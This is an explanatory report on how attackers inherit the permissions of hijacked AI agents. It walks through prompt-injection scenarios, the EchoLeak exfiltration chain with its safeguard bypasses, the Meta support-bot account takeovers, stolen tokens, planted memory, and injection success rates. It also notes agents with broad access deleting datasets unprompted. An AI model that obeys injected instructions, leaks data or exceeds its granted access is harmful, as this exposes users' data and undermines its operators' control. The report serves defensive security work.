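# How attackers inherit the permissions of a compromised AI agent, and why checks on identity miss it

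## What identity and permissions does an AI agent have inside an organisation?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as mail, databases and code repositories, whereas a chatbot only writes text. Like a new employee, an agent needs a name that the organisation's systems recognise, proof that the name is genuine, and rights to open particular files and services. Some agents have their own, and others borrow them from the people they work for. Either way, an attacker who takes control of the agent can use them without creating an account or breaking a login. How much access the attacker gets, and how easily anyone could notice, depends partly on choices an administrator made before the attack.

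### One request, from the user to the log

Suppose that Ana, an account manager at a manufacturing firm, types a question into the firm's sales assistant, which is an agent. She wants to know which customers in Lyon have contracts that end this quarter, and she wants a draft reminder to each of them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that publishes the internet's technical standards), divide such an exchange into six steps. Ana's request would go through them like this:

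1. Ana, who logged in to the firm's systems that morning, sends her question to the agent.
2. The agent program passes the model a bundle of text, the context. It contains Ana's words, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
3. The model returns text that names a tool and the inputs for it, here a contract search with "Lyon" and the last day of the quarter. This is a tool call.
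4. The agent program turns the tool call into a request to the customer database and attaches an access token.
5. The database server checks the token, runs the search, writes a line in its access log and returns the records. The agent adds the records to the context, and the model chooses the next tool call, this time to the mail system.
6. When the model has no more calls to make, the agent shows Ana the drafts.

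The middle steps of this sequence can repeat many times for one sentence from Ana. The model only produces text, and the program around it calls the database with whatever credential that program holds. The database can act on a request and a token alone, without receiving Ana's sentence or the model's reasoning.

In practice, many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server then sits between the agent and the database, and must authenticate to the database separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP does not yet fully standardise this second connection and that developers often build their own method. One tool call may therefore use two credentials, and the database's log may record only the second.

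### Names, proofs and rights

An identity is the name by which a system recognises a caller. Ana has one, and the sales assistant can have another. Anyone can state a name, so the system also requires a credential, a secret or token that proves who is calling. Ana's credential might be a passkey on her phone. When the sales assistant calls the database, its credential is the access token, which also carries permissions and usually expires.

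Authentication checks the credential to establish whether a request really comes from the sales assistant. South points out that when an agent works for a person, the system must authenticate both the agent software and the human, and must also capture the human's intention to hand over some authority. Authorisation comes afterwards and is the decision about whether this caller may do this thing, based on permissions. A permission is a right to perform a given action on a given resource, and it belongs to an identity or a token. The token in Ana's request might include permission to read contracts but not to delete a customer.

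A trust boundary separates insiders, whose requests a system accepts with fewer checks, from outsiders. The firm's database accepts valid tokens from the firm's identity provider, the central service that handles staff logins, so Ana does not have to log in again for each search. A customer has no such token. Like Ana, the sales assistant is inside the boundary. If it also queried an outside market-research service, its request would go to a system with its own accounts and rules. South finds today's identity standards much less adequate for such requests than for those within a single company.

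### How an agent gets its token

Applications usually use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, to get tokens that let them act in other systems. MCP also relies on OAuth, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

When Ana first connects the sales assistant to the customer database, the agent sends her browser to an authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the access the agent has asked for. The server returns a code to the agent. The agent authenticates itself to the server with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token. A later version of the same Internet Engineering Task Force draft, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), adds that the agent therefore doesn't need the user's own credentials,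 such as Ana's password.

In many systems the token is a short signed document with labelled fields. One field identifies the application that holds the token (the sales assistant), and another identifies the user the application acts for (Ana). Other fields identify the system that should accept the token and list the permissions it carries, called its scope. The database can verify the token itself or check with the authorisation server that the token is still valid.

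None of those fields has to specify Lyon or this quarter. An access token typically works for many transactions, and Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its scope broader than any one transaction needs. Ana asked about a handful of contracts, but until it expires, the token may well open every contract she can read.

OAuth also has a procedure that works without a user. The agent authenticates itself to the authorisation server and receives a token in its own name, with no approval screen. This suits an agent that runs on a schedule or serves a whole department.

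Specialists differ on how well OAuth suits agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single step of delegation from one application to one system, and that autonomous agents break both assumptions. This pushes developers who use OAuth unmodified towards one of two shortcuts. They let the agent reuse the user's own token, or they give it a broad key that never changes. South is more content with OAuth, at least where an agent works inside one company while its user waits. Ana's search is such a case, so the two accounts hardly conflict over it. On both accounts, problems would be likely if her agent kept working after she had gone home, or passed half the job to another agent.

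### Three ways to give an agent access

Some agents have their own accounts. An administrator registers the sales assistant in the company directory and grants it permissions, and the agent fetches tokens in its own name. South reports that identity vendors now sell products for this, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Staff can easily pick out the agent's activity in the log, but the entry doesn't include Ana's name unless the agent passes it along. Her rights don't limit the search either. The agent's permissions have to cover whatever any of its users may ask for, so Ana could receive records through it that she could not open herself. South therefore advises organisations to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output.

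Under delegated access, the agent acts for a named user and cannot have more rights than that user. Ana creates this arrangement when she gives approval on the OAuth screen. The token can identify both the user and the agent, so the log can too, but often it does not. South describes systems that log an agent's calls the same way as the user's own actions, so an investigator cannot tell whether Ana or her assistant opened a record. The remedy is to give the token a separate field for the acting party and record that field in the log.

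An agent can also impersonate Ana by using her credentials as if it were her. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes this as common. People give agents their personal and work credentials, and developers run agents on their own machines under their local user accounts. Impersonation lacks the main protection of delegated access, because the agent can do everything the account can do, not just what the user approved.

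In the remaining arrangement, many users share one service account with broad permissions, which belongs to a program rather than a person. A developer puts an API key, a fixed secret string, into the agent's configuration, and the agent uses it for everybody. Long-lived keys and tokens are often the quickest way to get a trial version running, according to NIST, but API keys give broad access to a service with no means of narrowing it. The key also proves very little about who is calling, since any person or program that has it can use it. Teams may have few good alternatives. South knows of no popular protocol for an agent that serves a group whose members have different rights, as in a shared chat channel.

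Ana's search might leave any of these entries in the database's log, depending on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Entry in the access log |
|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 14:02, sales-assistant, read contracts, allowed |
| Delegated access, with both identities in the log | 14:02, sales-assistant for ana, read contracts, allowed |
| Delegated access with only the user in the log, or impersonation | 14:02, ana, read contracts, allowed |
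| Shared service account | 14:02, crm-service, read contracts, allowed |

A good log would hold more than this. Kasselman and colleagues propose that each entry record at least the agent, the user behind it if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. It should also include any risk information that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. Even this entry would omit Ana's sentence and the text the model had read before it made the call. The draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task across systems, which would require the agent's own records as well as the database's.

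### What separates an agent from an older service account

Programs had accounts long before language models. A payroll job, for example, logs in every night, reads the same tables and writes the same file. To the database, an agent is a fairly similar kind of caller, although it arrives at its requests differently. Kasselman and colleagues class it as a workload, the industry's word for a running piece of software. South likewise starts from the view that an agent is at its core a client application, so the established rules on access apply to it.

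An agent's permissions are hard to set because the model determines its actions during the task, whereas a programmer fixed the payroll job's actions when writing it. The same question may lead the agent to act differently tomorrow. Security engineers aim for least privilege, the smallest set of rights that lets a program do its work, and they can specify that set for the payroll job. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to do this for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. An administrator who wants the sales assistant to handle unforeseen requests has an obvious reason to grant it too much access. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data in pursuit of a goal, and that this can cause damage such as the deletion of entire datasets or codebases, even with no attacker involved.

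An agent also reads things that the payroll job never would. Conventional software takes structured input, such as button clicks or form entries, which South treats as clear, auditable signs of what the user wants. An agent has to work out the user's intention from free text, scanned invoices, voice recordings or forwarded email threads, some of which outsiders wrote. If the contract record for a Lyon customer includes an email from that customer, the email enters the same context as Ana's question. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in what the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

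### How many organisations run agents

Official surveys give only a rough idea of agents' access, because they count a technology's users and do not measure what it can reach. One of the better recent surveys is from the Banque de France, which questioned some 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report in *AI is gaining ground in French firms* that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that 25% of those users had tools in a category that includes coding tools and AI agents. That is about 17% of all firms of that size. Some will have a coding tool but no agent, so the share with agents is probably lower. The survey did not ask which systems the tools could enter.

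Finance appears to be further along. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) puts the share of financial firms already experimenting with agents at 52%. Experiments don't necessarily involve live customer data, however, and around 21% of firms had gone beyond the pilot stage, according to law firm Burges Salmon's account of the findings, *An eye on AI in financial services*.

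These numbers have probably risen quickly since the spring. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government survey from early 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or roughly one business in a hundred. That survey included firms with as few as five employees, so the gap between its result and the French one can't be read as a growth rate.

Surveys of managers may also miss agents that staff have set up for themselves. In mid-2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The office suggested that independent use by employees might explain part of the difference. If a developer runs an agent on a laptop under their own account, the firm could easily leave it out of both its survey answers and its list of agents.

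## How does an attacker come to act with an agent's permissions?

An attacker inherits an agent's permissions by gaining control over how the agent uses them. Suppose that Ana's sales assistant may read contracts and write email drafts. After a successful attack, the assistant still has those two permissions and no others. The attacker has no more rights in the firm's directory than before, and usually has no entry there at all. The only change is that the attacker now influences, or fully determines, which of the permitted actions the assistant takes next and on which records.

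An intruder who adds an account to the administrators' group can be found by comparing today's list of members with last week's. That comparison won't reveal an attacker who acts with an agent's existing permissions, because the list stays the same. The attacker can use the agent's rights only for what the agent is allowed to do. This limit gives little protection if the agent can create accounts or reset passwords, since the attacker can then gain access that doesn't depend on the agent.

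Many attackers get only some of the agent's permissions. An attacker who has copied the agent's token can try every action the token allows, but one who can only influence the agent through text is limited to the tools its developer gave it, and the model may refuse the attacker's instructions.

### The compiler and the billing file

The underlying mistake is older than language models. In the late 1970s, a company called Tymshare rented out time on its computers, and its customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts how the compiler destroyed the company's billing records. Hardy describes the story as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

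1. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and it wrote them to a file in its own home directory. To make this possible, the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.
3. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
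4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found the licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

Every check in this sequence worked as designed. The compiler was genuine, and its licence covered the billing file. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence. It needed the licence to write statistics. It should have written the debugging output using only the user's rights, which did not cover the billing file, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy.

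The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had good reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use it to write the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

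### The same mistake in an agent

Suppose a customer in Lyon sends Ana's firm an email about ordinary business that also contains an instruction for any software that reads it. The instruction asks for the discounts that other customers receive. Someone files the email with the customer's contract. A week later, Ana asks the sales assistant for her reminders.

1. The contract search returns the email along with the contracts, and both enter the context.
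2. The model returns a tool call that Ana never asked for, a search for other customers' discounts.
3. The agent program attaches Ana's delegated token. The database finds that Ana may read discounts, and it answers.
4. The model puts the discounts into the draft reminder for the Lyon customer. If Ana sends it without reading closely, the attack has succeeded.

The parts correspond quite closely to Hardy's:

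| At Tymshare | At Ana's firm |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The sales assistant |
| The licence to write in the home directory | The access token |
| The user who supplied the file name | The customer who wrote the email |
| The operating system, which checked the licence | The database, which checks the token |
| The billing file | The other customers' discounts |

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents usually combine a developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, and that attackers exploit this lack of separation.

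The two cases differ, mostly in ways that favor the attacker. Hardy's user could supply only a file name, which determined where the compiler wrote but not what kind of action it took. Text in an agent's context can affect which tool the agent uses and the inputs to it, so an attacker can use a much larger part of P. The attack is less reliable against an agent, though, because a model may not follow the planted instruction, whereas the compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time.

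Delegated access solves only part of the problem. The user at Tymshare gained because the compiler had rights the user lacked. With delegated access, the assistant has no such extra rights for Ana to exploit, but the customer who wrote the email can still gain, because the customer has no rights in the database. If the assistant ran under its own account or a shared one, the customer might also obtain records that Ana can't open.

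Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to an AI agent. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have attached the right authority to each. In a model, no line of code separates the influence of Ana's question on the tool call from the influence of the customer's email. Some newer designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

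### Four routes to the same permissions

Prompt injection is only one way to gain an agent's permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked it first among threats to language-model applications in 2025. Its separate list for agents has a broader category for the abuse of identity and privileges, which makes sense because some attackers don't need to influence the model.

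**Stolen-token use.** The attacker finds a copy of the agent's token or API key, perhaps in a configuration file or at a supplier that hosts the agent, and uses it to make calls from their own machine. The thieves who took tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat agent in 2025 worked this way. The agent plays no part and may keep serving its users, so it doesn't matter how well its model resists manipulation. The limits that the developer built into the agent's tools don't apply either. Ana's assistant may only have a tool that searches contracts by city, but if its token permits downloading the whole contract table, the thief can download it. The stolen token works until it expires or somebody cancels it, which may be a long time for a fixed API key.

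In **prompt injection**, the attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the agent makes the calls itself, from its usual server and with its usual credential. The attacker never sees the credential. Placing the text is easy in many firms because their mail systems accept messages from outside the trust boundary. But the agent may never retrieve the text, or the model may not follow it, and the attacker still needs a way to receive whatever the agent finds.

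An attacker who can run code on the machine or in the process where the agent runs, for instance through ordinary malware, can make calls with the agent's credential from the agent's own network address. The attacker can also rewrite the agent's standing instructions or copy its tokens for use elsewhere. The damage depends heavily on what else the machine holds, which may be one token with narrow permissions on a dedicated server or access to a developer's whole account on a laptop.

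An attacker can gain the use of an agent's permissions through a malicious tool or plug-in, or through a note planted in the agent's memory. A tool's description and results both enter the agent's context, so a dishonest supplier can plant instructions in either. The tool is also a program, and if the agent passes it a token, the tool's operator can use that token from their own server. A user or administrator has to connect the tool first, so prevention depends as much on choosing suppliers as on resisting attacks. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and a planted note returns to the context each time the agent consults it. The agent may then act for the attacker weeks after someone has deleted the email that planted the note.

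| Route | Who makes the calls | From where | With which credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-token use | The attacker | The attacker's machine | A copy of the agent's token or key |
| Prompt injection | The agent | Its usual server | Its usual credential, or the user's delegated token |
| Control of the machine | The attacker's code, or the agent with altered instructions | The agent's usual machine | The agent's credential and any others stored there |
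| Malicious tool or plug-in | The agent, or the tool's own code | The agent's server or the tool operator's | The agent's credential, or one that the agent gave the tool |
| Planted memory | The agent, in a later session | Its usual server | Its usual credential |

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to gain access by other routes. In its 2025 tests, NIST gave an agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An agent that obeys gives the attacker control of the machine. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also mentions an evaluation in which injected text got agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to send out their users' login credentials. An attacker who receives those credentials no longer needs the agent. An investigator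 who finds a stolen token in use should therefore check whether an agent was hijacked first.

### EchoLeak, an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's own documents. When an employee asks about a project, it searches the mailbox, files, shared sites and chat history that this employee can open, and it adds the relevant passages to the model's context. Outsiders cannot log in to it. In January 2025, however, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which in outline went like this:

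1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a business request to its recipient and never mentions an AI assistant. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search returns the email together with internal material. The researchers had made this more likely by covering many everyday office topics in one long message.
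3. The model follows the email's instructions. It selects the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the address, with the information inside it, to the attacker's server.

The employee does not have to click anything. Two further safeguards should have stopped the last steps. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the other kept the browser from loading images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past the first with a form of link it missed, and past the second with an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on. They could also get the model to leave the email out of its list of sources, so the employee would see at most a broken image.

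Copilot made all the searches for a genuine employee and within that employee's rights. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, Copilot could not send email, so the attacker had to find another way to get the data out. Much of the attack's ingenuity went into this rather than into persuading the model, because inherited permission to read confidential files is of little use to an outsider who can't receive the contents.

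Copilot opened nothing that the employee could not have opened, so the result was not privilege escalation as defined at the start of this section, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as full privilege escalation. The attacker's access grew from nothing to whatever Copilot had retrieved for that employee. Ravia prefers the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia also compares Copilot to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. Tymshare's compiler used its licence in a similar way.

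EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) showed that attackers could have stolen data through a widely used product, but no actual theft is known. Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from a production system. That description fits the researchers' demonstration, but it also suggests there were victims, and nobody has found any. Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, said that no administrator's setting could have prevented this one. That may well have been true at the time, but Microsoft's later changes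 reportedly included an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context, which also means losing some useful answers.

### The Instagram takeovers

The attackers who took over thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 needed far less skill. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that in March, Meta had extended its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reported that until then, people who lost their accounts had no human support to turn to.

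Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker connected through a network address in or near the account holder's home town, started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked it, without hidden text or disguise, to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could use the code to set a new password.

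The stolen accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. The hackers posted pro-Iranian images on some accounts. They also took accounts with very short names, which they said had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected. The takeovers began on 17 April and went on for more than six weeks before Meta discovered them on 31 May.

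The total may be somewhat too high. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), whose passwords were reset through the tool, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. SecurityWeek notes that the rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

Two-factor authentication seems to have been an effective defence. The hackers said that their method failed against every account that used it, which is consistent with Meta's description of the attack. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that attackers sometimes faced enhanced security checks and apparently passed them with fake videos of their targets, made from the targets' Instagram pictures. Meta does not mention this in its notice to regulators, and the claim deserves some caution.

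Meta switched off the assistant on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* adds that some people reported that takeovers continued while Instagram was already sending notices.

### Was Meta's assistant compromised?

Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection. But Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely on the subject, argues that it hardly qualifies, because Meta had connected a support bot to a process that allowed anyone to take over an account with one request.

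Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, supports Willison's reading. It says that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in a separate piece of code, which should have rejected any request whose email address didn't match the one on file. Instead, the code sent reset links to strangers. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have let attackers take over the same accounts.

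On this evidence, the assistant was badly authorised rather than hijacked. A hijacked agent pursues an attacker's goal instead of its assigned one. This assistant did its assigned job, helping people in the chat get back into accounts, but did it for people who had no claim to those accounts. It was still a confused deputy, because it had authority over millions of accounts, the person in the chat had a rightful claim to one at most, and the code that carried out the reset never checked which one. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift made much the same point to Reuters, describing "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

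This conclusion is tentative, partly because Meta has an interest in placing the fault outside its AI product. If its developers had instructed the model to confirm ownership before requesting a reset, and the attackers got it to skip that step, then manipulating the model was part of the attack. Even then, the missing comparison of addresses would matter more, because the code could have rejected the request regardless of the model's output. Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that callers have long tricked human support staff in similar ways. A check in the code protects against both kinds of manipulation, and Meta says it will repair that check before it brings the assistant back.

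The classification made no difference to the attackers. They inherited the assistant's permission to send reset links, and used those links to set a new password for each account. The ceiling on inherited permissions gave little protection here, because the attackers could log in and read private messages even if the assistant could not.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Whether an outsider can hijack an agent depends a good deal on its model, and developers now publish measurements of how well their models resist. An experiment NIST published in January 2025 shows why these measurements need careful reading. NIST staff tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking, in a set of simulated workplaces called AgentDojo. The agent receives a legitimate task, such as handling a user's email, and encounters instructions planted by an attacker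 while doing it. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the planted task.

The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. NIST's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments they weren't designed for. The model had become good at resisting attacks its developers could have known about, but the 11% figure gave little indication of how it would do against others.

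Retrying also helped the attackers, raising the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% on a single try to 80% when the testers could try 25 times. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵, or practically 100%. The measured rate was lower, probably because the tasks differed so much, and retrying helps little with attacks that almost never work. Agents often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which is among the most dangerous things an agent can do, but they seldom completed a longer task that involved stealing files, deleting them and sending a ransom demand.

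About a year later, NIST reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising after so many attempts. But some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant one.

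The system cards that laboratories publish with new models suggest real but uneven progress in 2026. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in a constrained coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

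Later models did better. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark built by Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.41% of cases in coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.6 had also shown no failures in coding in the constrained test, so an administrator can't learn much from these numbers about an agent that reads web pages or mail.

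OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, published in October, are closer to that situation. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content. Direct attacks therefore succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, and indirect ones about once in 35.

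An attacker can make 35 attempts on an agent like Ana's, which reads email from strangers, for almost nothing. If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64%. The true figure could be lower, since repeated attempts on one agent often fail for the same reason, as they did in NIST's tests. It could be higher if the attacker writes new attacks for the agent's model instead of reusing those that OpenAI tested.

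## How far into internal systems does the inherited access reach?

An agent's entry in the company directory shows only part of what an attacker could reach through the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause surrounding systems to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. If the sales assistant can't open the payroll system but can get another agent to change a salary, that change is part of its effective authority.

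### Working out the reach of one agent

A security engineer at Ana's firm could estimate what an attacker would gain from one agent like this:

1. List everything that the agent's own account and keys allow, including actions for which the agent has no tool, since a thief with a copied key doesn't need one.
2. Add the rights the agent borrows from its users. Under delegated access these change with each user, so the answer for an administrator may be far larger than the answer for Ana.
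3. Search the data reached so far for passwords, keys and tokens, and add whatever each of them opens.
4. Add the actions that other agents and systems take at the agent's request, such as a payment program that pays any invoice the agent marks as approved.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add nothing new. A key in one folder may open a database that contains more keys.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among agents, describes research that treats the reach of access as a graph problem. Identities and resources are points, permissions are the lines between them, and an identity's reach is every resource those lines connect it to.

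The result is an upper limit, because a hijacked agent that finds a database password can use it only if it has a tool that connects to databases. Otherwise the attacker has to get the password out and use it from somewhere else.

Even step 1 can produce a long list. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that a developer connects to GitHub, a service that stores source code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the developer gives it an older type of token with broad scope, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can access. Automated programs commonly have more access than they need. The same paper cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had excess rights, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their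 permissions.

A single credential can also cover systems that people assume are separate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database incident in which one identity could reach both the primary data and the recovery data. An attacker who inherited deletion rights over both could destroy the records and the data needed to restore them. A warning in the agent's prompt would not reduce that access, because the destructive call would still be available.

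### Three hundred employees and two thousand folders

Suppose a firm has 300 employees and 2,000 shared folders, and each employee has permission to read 40 of the folders. The firm sets up an agent that answers questions using the folders' contents.

With delegated access, an attacker who hijacks the agent during Ana's session can read only her 40 folders. If the agent instead uses a shared account that can read everything, the attacker can read all 2,000 folders, 50 times as many. Hijacking a new trainee's session then gives the attacker the same access as hijacking the finance director's.

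The factor of 50 applies to one session. A planted email that many employees' searches retrieve could hijack the agent many times, with a different set of 40 folders each time. If each employee's folders were a random selection, the expected number of folders open to the attacker after *k* employees would be

2,000 × (1 − 0.98^*k*)

That gives about 366 folders after 10 employees and about half of the total after 35. The real number would probably rise more slowly, because colleagues in one department tend to share folders. Delegated access protects well against a single hijacking but much less against an attack that succeeds across the firm. The count also treats all folders as equal, though one payroll folder may be worth more to a thief than many others.

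An attacker who takes over an employee's account can also get data that the employee can't access directly, by using an agent that has access to it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare warns that a colleague without access to patient data can get it through an agent built by someone who has that access.

### Reading and sending together

The agent described so far can only read, so an outsider who hijacks it still needs a way to get the data out, as in EchoLeak. If the agent could send mail but not read the folders, the attacker could use it to send fraudulent messages from a genuine company address, but those messages could contain only information that the attacker or the agent already had.

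If the firm lets the agent read any folder and send mail to any address, the attacker can have it mail the contents of any folder to anyone. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that conventional access control evaluates each request separately, so it approves the reading and then the sending. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on GitHub users that involved all three, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

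Muruaga measured what an attacker can do with such permissions once the model no longer blocks the attack. In the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo, the test program inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Without added defences, attempts to send data or money to the attacker succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the workplace. Some failed because the agent had not yet retrieved the data that the attacker wanted. The permissions themselves stopped very little, but these rates don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in practice, because the test skips the step of getting the model to make the call.

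Administrators can create the combination without noticing, because they often approve tools one at a time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of the MCP servers it examined had at least one tool that an attacker could use to bring in instructions, collect private data or send it out. Mail and communication servers were the most common route for sending data out. One server may read the data and another send it, so reviewing each server alone could miss the danger.

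The distinction between reading and sending data matters less when the attacker has stolen a token. The system returns the data to whoever makes the call, so read permission is enough for the attacker to copy it to their own machine.

### When one agent hands work to another

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. Suppose Ana's assistant has access to her 40 folders. It asks a second agent to analyse sales in three of them, and that agent asks a third to draw a chart from one. *Overlaying Governance*, a 2026 paper on delegation, distinguishes full delegation, in which the delegate can do everything its delegator can, from forms that limit which resources the delegate can use, how many further handovers are allowed, or how long the delegation lasts.

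If each agent passes on only what the next one needs, the three agents can reach 40, 3 and 1 folders respectively. With full delegation, each can reach 40. In Muruaga's version of the narrower design, a central system calculates the next agent's rights at each hop as the overlap between what its role allows and what the previous agent had, so rights never grow along the chain.

In this example, full delegation leaves the access at 40 folders but lets an attacker get it through any of three agents. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, an article by an employee of the identity company Okta, argues instead that each handover multiplies access. If each agent in the example has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that an attacker reaches all 40 folders is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With narrowed rights it is 1%, because only Ana's assistant has all 40. Spending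 limits, unlike folder access, can add up. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, observe that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will buy two items, even if the user wanted one.

Access can grow, however, if agents pass a task along without the limits on Ana's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which the last agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The folder server then can't apply Ana's limit of 40 folders. If that credential opens all 2,000, a task that began with delegated access can now open as many folders as a shared account could.

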